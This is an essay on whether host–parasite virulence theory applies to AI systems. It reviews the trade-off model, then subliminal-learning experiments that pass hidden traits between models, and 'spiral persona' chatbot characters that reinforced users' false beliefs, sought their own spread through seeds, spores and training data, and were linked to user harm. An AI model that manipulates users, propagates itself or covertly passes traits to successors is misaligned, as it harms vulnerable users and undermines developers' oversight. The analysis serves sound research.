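# Where the host–parasite analogy fails for AI systems

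## What virulence theory says and what has been borrowed from it

Virulence theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that tries to explain how much harm parasites do to their hosts. Parasites range from those that kill nearly every host they infect to those that cause hardly any illness. Since the early 1980s, most biologists have tried to explain this variation by asking which level of harm lets a parasite spread furthest. More recently, several writers have applied the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems run on machines that people build and power, people decide which systems to copy, and some systems take up much of their users' time and attention. This makes them a little like parasites, or like partner species that benefit their hosts. If the likeness is close enough, the study of infectious disease might help forecast what AI will do to the people it depends on.

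There are at least four reasons to doubt that the analogy is close enough. A virus passes on genes, but nobody has settled what the equivalent is for AI. Engineers design much of the variation among AI systems, while mutations in a virus arise without foresight. People breed AI systems as well as host them. A few companies control most of the AI lineages. How much these differences weaken the analogy depends on what biologists actually claim, and one claim still in circulation is a belief they gave up decades ago.

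### Terms

A symbiont is an organism that lives on or in another organism, its host, and draws resources from it. A symbiont is a parasite if it leaves the host worse off than the host would be alone, and a mutualist if it leaves the host better off. Parasites in this sense include viruses and bacteria as well as worms and fleas. A strain is a variant of a parasite whose copies share its traits. Transmission, the passage of a symbiont from one host to another, is vertical when it runs from parent to offspring and horizontal when it runs between hosts that need not be related.

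Fitness means success at leaving descendants. A host's fitness is roughly its number of surviving offspring. The usual measure of a parasite's fitness is R0, the basic reproduction number, which is how many new hosts one infected host infects in a population where everyone else is susceptible. An infection spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Virulence is harder to define. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review by Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), gives the most general definition as the loss of host fitness that infection causes. Mathematical models nearly always use a narrower one, the extra death rate among infected hosts. Experimenters can seldom measure either, so they record weight loss, anaemia or the share of cases that die. These measures are not interchangeable. Cressler and colleagues warn that the share of cases that die can evolve in the opposite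 direction from the death rate in the models. Anyone who applies the theory to AI has to choose a measure again, with less to base the choice on, since the harm a chatbot might do to its user is seldom death.

### The trade-off model

Roy Anderson and Robert May published the dominant model in 1982. According to *Death is overrated*, a 2023 article, the model had to explain why pathogens harm their hosts at all and why they do not harm them more. Anderson and May's answer was that the fast multiplication that harms the host also helps the parasite spread. It produces more copies of the parasite, so each contact with a new host is more likely to pass the infection on. But it also uses up more of the host and kills it sooner, and in most diseases a dead host infects nobody.

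In symbols:

R0 = β(α) / (m + α)

Here α is virulence, the extra death rate per day that the infection causes. The transmission rate, β, is the number of new infections per day, written β(α) because it depends on α. The remaining term, m, is the rate at which infections end for any other reason, such as recovery or an unrelated death. Infections end at a total rate of m + α, so the average infection lasts 1/(m + α) days, and R0 is β(α) multiplied by that duration. *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission* (Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues, 2019) uses a fuller version in which the number of hosts appears separately and recovery can also slow as virulence rises.

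Suppose β = √α, so quadrupling the harm doubles the transmission rate, and m = 0.04 per day. Three strains then compare as follows.

| Virulence α (per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection | R0 | Infections that end in death from the parasite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 days | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.5 days | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 5 days | 2.0 | 80% |

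The mildest strain keeps its host infectious for 20 days and infects one new host every ten days. The harshest strain spreads four times as fast, but its host is infectious for only five days. Both therefore cause 2.0 new infections per host. A strain in between causes 2.5 and will outgrow them both.

Calculus gives the exact peak. Differentiating √α/(m + α) with respect to α gives

dR0/dα = (m − α) / (2√α (m + α)²)

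The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on m − α. R0 rises with virulence until it peaks at α = m, which is 0.04 here, and then falls.

"Intermediate" means only that the optimum is neither zero nor maximum harm. In this example, half of all infected hosts die of the infection at the optimum. If m doubles because hosts are dying of something else or recovering sooner, the optimal virulence doubles too, since a parasite gains little by sparing a host that it will soon lose anyway. Cressler and colleagues count this among the most widely accepted predictions of the theory, although the experiments they review have had mixed results.

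The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve that relates transmission to harm. The square root is one example of a curve that flattens, so each further increase in harm adds less transmission than the last. If β instead rises in a straight line, say β = kα, then R0 = kα/(m + α), which keeps rising towards k as α increases. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that a straight-line trade-off selects for maximum virulence and a flattening one for an intermediate level. If transmission does not depend on harm at all, R0 is highest at α = 0 and the parasite should become harmless. The same formula can therefore predict maximum, intermediate or zero virulence, depending on the curve, and the curve for a given parasite has to be measured.

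The model makes three other assumptions. First, strains must differ in how hard they exploit their hosts, and their copies must inherit the difference; otherwise selection cannot act. Second, many infections must be competing, because chance outweighs selection when there are few. Visher and colleagues make this point about the start of epidemics, when the infection of a few sociable people can determine which mutant spreads. Third, harm to the host must reduce the parasite's transmission. The α is in the denominator only because a dead host stops infecting others, so selection does nothing to reduce harm that leaves transmission unchanged.

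That last condition fails fairly often in nature. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023) list ten assumptions behind the model in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* They point out that people can catch Ebola from corpses, and that some diseases do their damage after the infectious period is over. COVID-19 victims mostly die after they have stopped infecting others, so their deaths do little to reduce the virus's spread, and Kun and colleagues conclude that the model cannot forecast whether COVID-19 will become milder or worse.

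### Six conclusions

Six conclusions that come from this body of work, or that people credit to it, turn up in arguments about AI.

1. Intermediate harm: selection favours a level of harm between zero and the maximum, because exploitation speeds transmission and shortens the time available for it.
2. Transmission route: a parasite that needs a healthy host in order to spread evolves to be mild, and one that can spread without a healthy host can afford to be harsh.
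3. Within-host competition: when different strains share one host, selection favours those that exploit it faster, and the host suffers more.
4. Imperfect defence: a defence that hinders a parasite without stopping it selects for strains that evade it or, in some cases, for strains that do more harm.
5. Loss of dependence: a symbiont's restraint towards its host lasts only while the symbiont needs the host.
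6. Eventual mildness: parasites grow mild with time and rarely wipe out their hosts.

The first is the trade-off model. The second has the best evidence, at least for vertical transmission. A parasite that passes from parent to child cannot spread if it kills or sterilises its host before the host has children. Cressler and colleagues report strong support from comparisons between species and from experiments that changed the mix of vertical and horizontal transmission. One experiment used phage lambda, a virus of bacteria that can either burst its host cell and infect others or lie dormant in the cell's genome and pass to the daughter cells. A strain that mostly burst cells dominated early in the epidemic, when uninfected cells were plentiful, and a strain that mostly lay dormant took over as uninfected cells ran out. The experimenters had predicted both the pattern and its size from a mathematical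 model, which is rare in this field. The other half of the conclusion, that parasites carried by water or insects should be more harmful, has weaker support. For insect-borne diseases, the formal models do not support the simple verbal argument in general, and the evidence is mixed.

For competition within a host, the logic is that of an overgrazed common. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, gives it in a very compact form. Let each member of a group exploit a shared resource with intensity I, and let the group's average intensity be G. A member's share of the resource is I/G, and the value of the resource shrinks as 1 − G, so the member's payoff is (I/G)(1 − G). Frank shows that the intensity which no member can profit by changing is

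z* = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the behaviour of group members, which among organisms usually comes from kinship. Put the strains inside one host in the place of the group. If they are all copies of one strain, r is 1, nobody gains at a neighbour's expense, and exploitation in this stripped-down model falls to nothing. If they are unrelated, r is near 0 and each strains the host to the limit, because whatever one leaves another will take. Real infections behave somewhat like this: in mice that carried several strains of malaria at once, the most harmful strain dominated. The simple trade-off model leaves all of this out, since it allows only one strain per host.

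Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, is the standard example for the fourth conclusion. Vaccines against it keep birds alive but do not stop them from catching the virus or passing it on, and the virus has become more virulent since vaccination began. In the formula, a vaccine of this kind lowers the death rate at any given level of exploitation, so a strain that exploits its host harder loses less transmission to the host's death. Cressler and colleagues cite evidence that vaccinated flocks now sustain strains so lethal that they would otherwise die out. In the simple models, a vaccine that blocks infection altogether creates no such pressure. The conclusion therefore depends on what a defence does, and the term "imperfect" covers defences that work in different ways.

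The fifth conclusion also follows from the formula. If the host's death no longer ended transmission, α would vanish from the denominator, leaving R0 = β(α)/m, and selection would favor more harm as long as it increased transmission. But a symbiont with no use for its host would gain nothing by exploiting it, and neither harming nor helping the host would affect its spread. Removing the selection against harm therefore does not by itself create selection for it. For example, Cressler and colleagues describe two systems in which parasites can also grow outside their hosts. Conditions outside the host led to milder infections in one and harsher infections in the other.

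### The belief in eventual mildness

The sixth conclusion is much older than the trade-off model, which does not support it. Kun and colleagues trace it to the American pathologist Theobald Smith, around the start of the twentieth century. Known as the law of declining virulence, it held that a parasite gains nothing by damaging its host and so must end up harmless. The argument is valid if transmission has no connection with harm, which is the case above where R0 peaks at α = 0. Anderson and May's main point was that the two are connected. Under their model, a parasite evolves toward an optimum level of harm, so it may become milder or harsher depending on where it starts.

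The best-known example of declining virulence is myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to kill off its rabbits. At first the virus killed almost every rabbit it infected, so it had little room to become more lethal. It became less lethal, but then the rabbits evolved resistance, and newer strains of the virus evolved a stronger ability to suppress the rabbits' immune systems in response. Very lethal strains still circulate. HIV has become milder in Uganda, stayed about the same in Switzerland and become more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Acevedo and colleagues call evidence for a general decline scarce, and *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, a 2026 modelling paper, repeats the conclusion that experiments could not confirm a universal trend.

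The claim that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts is often made alongside the claim that they grow mild, but it needs a separate argument. In the fuller formula, R0 is proportional to the number of susceptible hosts. As hosts die, the parasite has fewer to infect, and a parasite with an R0 of 2.5 starts to decline once fewer than 40% of them are left. This can happen even if the parasite remains as lethal as ever. The scarcity of hosts protects the host species, but not the individuals that die before hosts become scarce. The protection fails if the parasite can persist in another species or outside any host.

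### How well the trade-off model has fared

There is little direct evidence for the model, though researchers have organised a field around it for forty years. Acevedo and colleagues went through 6,122 studies and found 29 that measured at least one of the model's core relationships in animals well enough to use. They reanalysed the raw data from each in the same way, looking for a rising relationship and then for the flattening that an intermediate optimum requires.

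The analysis supported two links in the chain. Parasites that multiply faster do more harm. Across the eight studies that met the strictest criteria, an increase of one standard deviation in replication was associated with an increase of about 0.62 standard deviations in virulence. Parasites that multiply faster also transmit better, with a corresponding figure of 0.95 from four studies. These results are a little fragile. If one study of monarch butterflies is excluded, the strict estimate for replication and virulence is no longer statistically significant. The analysis also could not establish that the curve flattens for either link.

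The evidence was weaker for the relationship between virulence and transmission, which gives the model its name. No study of it met the strict criteria. Nine met looser ones, and together they gave a slope of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.29, which is no detectable relationship. Kun and colleagues describe this result as roughly the shape the model requires, though not statistically significant, which seems generous for an estimate so close to zero. The result does not refute the model either, because with nine studies and such a large standard error, a substantial slope in either direction could go undetected. The only usable study of virulence and recovery was Anderson and May's own.

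Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that strains of a house finch eye bacterium that caused worse swelling spread faster to uninfected birds, as the model assumes. *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* (Silva and Koella, 2025) reports results that fit the theory less well. For six host generations, Silva and Koella let a microscopic parasite of mosquitoes spread only early in its host's life in some lines and only late in others. Theory predicted that early transmission would produce the more harmful parasite, but the late-transmitted lines were more harmful and killed their mosquitoes sooner. Infections with more spores, and so more capacity to infect, did have higher death rates, so the association behind the trade-off was present even though the prediction based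 on it failed.

The theory's comparative predictions seem to hold up better than its assumptions. Visher and colleagues list seven systems, including malaria and HIV in humans, in which R0 seems to peak at intermediate virulence, and the experiments on vertical transmission mostly came out as theorists expected. Part of the trouble, according to Cressler and colleagues, is that experimenters seldom measure the quantities in the models and theorists seldom model what experimenters can measure. Anyone borrowing from the theory can be fairly confident that more vertical transmission means less harm, but not in a forecast of the level of virulence at which a particular parasite will settle, even for a well-studied virus.

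### Who applies these ideas to AI

The most direct borrowing is Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology*, which is about "spiral personas", characters that chatbots take on in conversation and that spread when users post text that brings out the same character elsewhere. Douglas uses the analogy to make forecasts, reasoning that if these personas really resemble parasites, parasitology should yield predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The predictions are based on transmission routes, competition within hosts and the evasion of countermeasures. The essay also argues that selection against harm to humans ends once humans play no part in transmission. Three parasitologists read the essay and found it broadly sensible as parasitology.

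Others use the theory to argue about catastrophe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers feral AI, meaning AI that reproduces without human choice or supervision. He accepts the fourth conclusion, that attempts to eradicate such AI would select for strains that are harder to kill, but is reassured by the second half of the sixth, that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that present-day AI is closer to a domesticated animal than to a wild one. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their warning that uncontrolled evolution may be nearer than he thinks.

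Two theoretical papers from November 2026 start from mutualism and address whether AI's need for people can keep AI beneficial to them. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that it cannot once AI is far more capable than humans. Lo and Zhao (2026) find in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that it can, as long as people direct their help to the systems that benefit them and those systems still need the help.

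These writers differ on what evolves. For Lo and Zhao, it is a lineage of AI systems that share weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares neural network designs to a virus that cannot live without its bacterial host, and human evaluation to that host. Douglas's parasite is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, rather than a model, a design or the persona that users talk to.

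## What exactly would be the parasite? The missing unit of inheritance

The trade-off model works only if the copies of a strain inherit its level of harm. But the people who apply virulence theory to AI have not agreed on what a strain would be, so nobody can test whether two cases involve the same strain, as a virologist can by sequencing the virus from two patients.

### What selection requires

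The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the usual test in 1970. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives it in three parts: members of a population differ from one another (variation), some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). In organisms, the resemblance comes mostly from genes, but genes are not part of the test.

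Heredity comes in degrees. If a trait in offspring is plotted against the same trait in their parents, the slope of the line shows how much of a difference between parents reappears between their offspring. A slope of 1 means all of it does, and a slope of 0 means none does. For virulence theory, the trait has to be harm. A population of AI systems could pass on tone, vocabulary and favourite topics perfectly, but the theory would still not apply if the harm was not inherited.

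Two kinds of thing can meet the conditions. A replicator is something that other things copy, including whatever makes it different from others of its kind. The standard example is a gene. A reproducer is an individual that produces new individuals of its own kind, whether or not they are copies. A person is a reproducer but not a replicator, because a child is a mixture of two parents.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) sets three conditions for reproduction: a new individual appears, particular existing individuals are the main cause of it, and parent and offspring are of the same kind. He deliberately keeps these conditions permissive. Bacteria reproduce with their own machinery, but he also counts "scaffolded" reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves, as viruses depend on cells. Needing engineers, data centres or users in order to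 multiply therefore does not by itself disqualify AI systems. The offspring also does not have to contain any of the parent's material. A prion, for example, is a misfolded protein that passes on only its shape, by making other proteins misfold in the same way.

Rainey's experiment involved even more outside help than viruses need. It used 60 small wells, each holding a mixture of red and green fluorescent bacteria. Every 48 hours the experimenters kept the 30 mixtures closest to yellow, an even balance of the two colours, and used two samples from each to start the next 60. After 35 rounds, yellow mixtures remained. When the experimenters instead picked the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells took over every well. A mixture cannot reproduce as a mixture, so the experimenters had to copy it themselves, but selection still worked on the mixtures. Rainey argues that AI on personal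 devices could evolve in this way too, as half of a partnership with its owner, if parents had to copy the contents of their devices to their children's.

So human involvement does not disqualify AI. The candidates have to be tried one at a time.

### Weights and model families

The obvious candidate is the file of weights. Copying it gives perfect heredity, so a company that runs a model on ten thousand machines has ten thousand copies with the same abilities and faults. But the copying produces no variation. It is also unclear whether the copies count as separate individuals, a puzzle Godfrey-Smith discusses for plants. All Red Delicious apple trees descend by cuttings from one tree in Iowa, and some biologists would count such a clone as a single, scattered individual. On that view, a company that copies its model to another data centre enlarges one individual rather than creating new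 ones. Godfrey-Smith adds that plant clones are not truly identical, because branches of an old oak that separated centuries ago have accumulated different mutations. Copies of a weights file do not diverge in this way, since computers detect and correct copying errors.

Selection can still act on models that are copied exactly. If several models exist and people prefer one of them, its share of the running copies will grow. But this only changes the proportions of existing models, and it stops once the favourite has replaced the others. Virulence theory predicts how harmful a parasite will eventually become, and that prediction depends on a supply of new variants. Suppose the earlier comparison had started with only the mildest and harshest of the three strains, each with an R0 of 2.0. With exact copying, they would have stayed tied, and the better strain in between would never have appeared.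 New variants of AI models come from training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which are separate from copying.

A model family, a series of models from one developer, does change over time. A new version may keep much of the old one's code, training data and methods, and sometimes its weights. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes this as "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update the system, improvements carry over, and the result looks more like one long-lived learner than a parent with offspring. He compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on what they acquired during their lives. Versions resemble each other, but they hardly form a population, because a new version usually replaces the old one.

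Models with openly published weights come closer. Anyone can fine-tune a copy and publish the result, others can fine-tune that, and each derived model keeps most of what its parent had. These models form a branching tree with heredity and variation, though people make every branch.

### What one model's output passes to another

Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which creates a second channel of inheritance. This channel can carry traits that the text doesn't appear to contain, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student",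 which starts as an ordinary copy of the same model, on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat" more than it did before, although its training never mentioned cats.

In the original experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the model both started from, or at least behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher by the measure used to train the teacher. Transfer between different models is harder but possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work that achieved it by using questions on a broad range of subjects instead of number lists.

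One step of training is only one generation, and selection could not act on a trait that vanished in the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a trait through ten generations. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to favour owls, then trained a chain of students, each on number lists generated by the model before it. Every student began as a fresh copy of the original model, so the numbers were the only link between generations. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the steep first drop, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value per generation.

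This is heredity, but the trait is only partly passed on, and if it kept weakening at this rate, it would need some selection in its favour to last. The figures also overstate how well the channel works. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of their output consisted of clean number lists. Eight teachers that differed only in the random seed used to train them all mentioned owls every time, but the usable share of their output ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so in epidemiological terms they differed greatly in infectiousness despite showing the trait equally.

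The trait could also persist where a check of behaviour alone would have missed it. Chatbots usually run with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. When Vo and colleagues removed the one they had used in training, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls entirely. Yet the students' internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-trained teachers, and when the researchers added a student's shift to the original model, that model began to mention owls even with no system prompt.

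Nief and colleagues think that the whole channel is fragile. They found that it worked only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added adjustments and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one set-up, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt they had trained under and 12.9% with none, against 8.9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect only with small adjustments, but treats this as a clue to how it works. In their account, telling the teacher to love cats is much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, and the student learns a vector that points the same way. It is unclear how far either finding applies to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues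 obtained the effect reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

This channel provides variation as well as heredity, and nobody has to design that variation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often shifted towards colours related to the teacher's. An engineer would consider these shifts copying errors, but they could also supply new variants for selection to act on.

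The experiments lack selection and harm. No lineage competed with another, and most of the traits were preferences for particular animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this type cannot distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has acquired only the concept. A student that keeps mentioning owls may not prefer them. The distinction would matter a good deal for a harmful trait, since a model that keeps mentioning manipulation may not manipulate anyone.

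### The spiral personas

The spiral personas started most of the talk about AI parasites. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) documents them. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, in case using AI distorted the record.

Almost no cases that fit the pattern date from before January 2025. A few appeared between then and the end of March, and many more at the start of April, nearly always involving GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. In a typical case, the user announced that their AI had "awakened". The user's earlier interests faded from the account, and the user and the persona began to sign posts together as a "dyad", the communities' term for such a pair. Many pairs went on to start a project, such as a manifesto, a discussion forum or a campaign for AI rights. The personas had much in common, especially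 a preoccupation with spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness.

Two kinds of text matter most for inheritance. A "seed" is a short prompt that brings out a persona of this general type when someone pastes it into a chatbot. A "spore" is a longer record of one specific persona, which lets a user revive it in a new conversation or move it to another model. Users and their chatbots wrote seeds, tested them, and posted them. Another stated aim of some of the manifestos was to get into the training data of future models.

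Lopez judged that most of the personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, but found that their effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. In a March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez estimated that about 30% of cases had a project.

These observations establish that the phenomenon existed and what it looked like, but they are much weaker evidence about virulence because Lopez found the cases by searching Reddit. A persona whose user never posted anything would not have turned up, so the sample consists of personas that had already got their users to spread something. It cannot show whether harmful personas spread more than harmless ones did, the relationship the trade-off model depends on.

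Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the model as the material it runs on. Douglas disagrees in *Persona Parasitology*. Douglas argues that a person under the influence of a spiral persona is clearly not the parasite, because the person is not what multiplies, and that the same should hold for the character in the model. The parasite is then the underlying pattern, and the persona is a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of influenza.

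A persona may be kind, and sincerely so as far as anyone can tell, while the pattern behind it spreads by exhausting its users. If users work harder to spread a persona that seems to suffer, patterns that produce such personas will become more common, whether or not anything suffers. To judge how dangerous a persona is, people should therefore look at what happens to its users and give little weight to how it talks.

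Douglas's candidate for the parasite is a pattern, but there is no agreed way to decide whether two posts carry the same one, as there is for viruses, whose sequences can be compared. Douglas admits that these patterns can mix freely, so a "strain" may not stay distinct as a biological one does, though a persona with a strong sense of identity may resist mixing. Developers also replace the models every few months, which may end many lineages.

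The text is the part people can observe. Pasting copies it exactly, and users and chatbots also rewrite it, so it has both fidelity and variation. Some versions presumably work better than others. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got the right sort of persona about half the time. At that rate, seeds alone could keep the number of cases from falling only if each case led at least two more people to try a seed.

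It is less certain whether the text carries the traits that matter. According to Lopez, the main themes seem mostly to have arisen independently, and some users were upset to find what they took for their own discoveries in other people's posts. According to the update, the behaviour usually appeared without any seed. If GPT-4o produced much the same persona whatever text came before, then differences between texts had little effect, and the slope of offspring on parent was close to zero. Douglas suggests in a footnote that prions may be a better comparison than viruses, because they too can arise spontaneously and then convert what is around them.

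### An attempt to copy a persona on purpose

*Persona self-replication experiment*, published in April 2026 by researchers who had also written *The Artificial Self*, bears directly on this. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained a copy of GPT-4o to be receptive to it. That copy, in character and with help from a more capable model, then specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers trained both an ordinary GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different developer, on the same set of conversations that followed the specification.

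In one of their two tests, each model rated seven descriptions of what it might be, with no text in its context to evoke the persona. The score was its rating of the "awakened" description minus the average of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the receptive parent +0.88 and the offspring +1.38. So the training had changed the weights, and the offspring favoured the identity at least as strongly as its parent did. The effect was much smaller in Llama, where the score rose from +0.25 to +0.42. Each score is based on only four trials.

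In the other test, the parent had to pick out its own answer from pairs that each included one of the offspring's. When both models had the text that describes the persona, the parent was right in 58% of 50 pairs. The researchers call this no better than chance, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Without the text, the parent was right 98% of the time.

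The parent chose answers from ordinary GPT-4o, which had the text but no special training, over its own in 39 of 50 pairs. Much of what made the persona recognisable therefore seems to have come from the text, at least on the model where the persona originated. But the researchers stress that pasting a conversation into a different model does not reliably bring back the same character. A text may therefore carry a persona well between copies of one model but poorly between different models, much as some viruses do well in only one species.

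The experiment shows heredity over one generation, in the laboratory and with the researchers supplying the means. It had no competing variants, so it is not evidence that personas evolve.

### Is it selection at all?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that evolution had little to do with the spiral personas. One reader of *Persona Parasitology* argued in the comments that training explains them better. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data, and some people find it very engaging. A model trained to win approval or hold attention will learn to produce such text when a conversation leans that way, and then to steer conversations towards it. On this account, the behaviour comes from the weights that training produced, and the seeds and spores are incidental. The strongest evidence for this is that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

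The training account is probably right about where the personas came from. It explains why one model started nearly all of them, why they resembled one another, and why they appeared without seeds. The fading is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Suppose that each spontaneous case leads to R further cases on average, each of those to R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the chain adds up to

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

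cases, and a fraction R of them came from other cases. With R at 0.5, half of all cases would be due to transmission, and the outbreak would still die away once the spontaneous cases stopped. Withdrawing GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's decision, also removed the model most susceptible to seeds, so R itself would have fallen. The decline shows that the personas could not sustain themselves on the models that were left. It does not show that they never spread from one user to another.

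Defenders of the evolutionary reading reply that selection among patterns doesn't require genes. People passed on methods of preparing food and rules of conduct for thousands of years without knowing why they worked, and the better ones spread. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, has no term for genes. Defenders add that selection still applies when AI systems can reason about what will spread, because if a chatbot tries several versions of a message, its readers still determine which survives.

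This is correct in principle, but no predictions follow from it alone. A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* compared the parasite view to an account of Christianity that describes an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Users who think they are helping a conscious being in distress have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Another reader answered that variants that claim to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. The first replied that this is itself a theory about human psychology, and that without such a theory nobody can say in advance which texts will spread. That seems right, and it also applies to the formula for R0, because a text's transmission rate β depends on why people pass it on.

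### What would count as fitness

Each candidate gives a different answer to what selection would be maximising.

| Candidate | How faithfully it passes on | Source of variants | What its fitness would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exactly | Training and fine-tuning, separate from copying | Running copies |
| Model family | Loosely | Developers' changes | Successors and derived models |
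| Training data and model outputs | Partly, and best between models with the same base | Imperfect transfer, changes in the data | Models trained on them |
| Persona | Well on its original model with its text, less well elsewhere | Text, model and user together | Conversations in which it appears |
| Text that evokes a persona | Exactly when pasted | Rewriting by users and chatbots | New conversations and posts that it leads to |

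The choice matters because the same harm to a user can limit the spread of one candidate but not another. A seed might lead a user to post it on fifty forums in a week and then, exhausted, give up chatbots for good. The text has spread, but the model has lost a user, and if many users leave this way, its developer may run fewer copies of it. A persona that kept one contented user for years and never appeared in public would help the weights persist but do nothing to spread the text. A claim that selection will make "the AI" milder or harsher therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify which candidate we are counting.

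Text that evokes personas, or the wider pattern Douglas has in mind, is the best candidate for virulence reasoning because it multiplies through hosts, it varies, and many versions can compete at once. α would be the rate at which harm to users stops them from passing the text on, and β the number of new users each one brings in per week. Training data could support the same reasoning if harmful traits passed through it as favourite animals do, and if they lasted. Weights support a weaker version, in which people choose among finished models but their choices create nothing new. The persona is best treated as a symptom from which to judge the harm, as Douglas does.

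Even for texts, one condition remains untested. Seeds would have to differ in how much harm they cause on the same model with similar users, and the descendants of more harmful seeds would have to be more harmful too. If the harm depends mainly on the model and the user, years of competition could make seeds very good at spreading without making them more or less harmful.

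## Designed rather than random variation

Selection can act only on variants that already exist, so the outcome depends partly on where new variants come from. In organisms, they come mainly from mutation. Mutations have physical causes, and some are much more common than others, but biologists call them random because their chance of occurring does not depend on whether they would help. An antibiotic kills bacteria that lack resistance, but the bacteria's need for resistance does not make the mutation that confers it more likely.

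Mutations are also rare and mostly small. According to *The Selfish Machine*, the machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, but proofreading and repair reduce the rate in organisms such as plants and animals to one in ten billion or less. Harris (2026) adds in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations are roughly reversible, since a later one can undo an earlier one.

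A population that varies in this way tends to settle around a fitness peak, where selection towards the peak balances the scatter from mutation. Even then, the variation affects which peak the population settles on. Suppose that two traits matter and that one peak is only as wide as a typical mutation is large. In Harris's model, so many offspring fall off this peak that the population on it grows at only 38% of the rate at its summit. On a peak half as high but ten times as wide, the population grows at 90% of that peak's summit rate. This is 45% of the taller peak's summit rate, so the population settles on the wider peak. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

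The trade-off model predicts that parasites will settle at an intermediate level of harm. It assumes that new strains will be a little milder or harsher than the old ones, and that selection will keep those closer to the optimum. Harris argues that AI systems that design their own successors would not settle in this way. Their descendants could have little in common with them after one generation, and the space of possible programs is so large that a lineage would almost never return to a design it had left. If so, such a lineage may never settle at any level of harm.

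### How AI models change

Most changes to an AI model happen in training, which adjusts the model to raise a score, whereas a parasite's mutations occur whether or not they help it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers, then gives it prompts, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Chance affects the starting weights and the order of the data, but the score determines the direction of each adjustment.

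Engineers also redesign models deliberately. They can replace the architecture, the training data or the reward signals in one step, with some idea of what will happen. A developer can adopt a method that a rival recently published, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, so a useful change does not have to arise separately in each lineage.

AI systems now propose some of the changes themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, test the results, and keep the successful versions to rewrite further. In Harris's model, people choose which proposed successors to run but do not control what the systems propose.

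### Darwinian spaces

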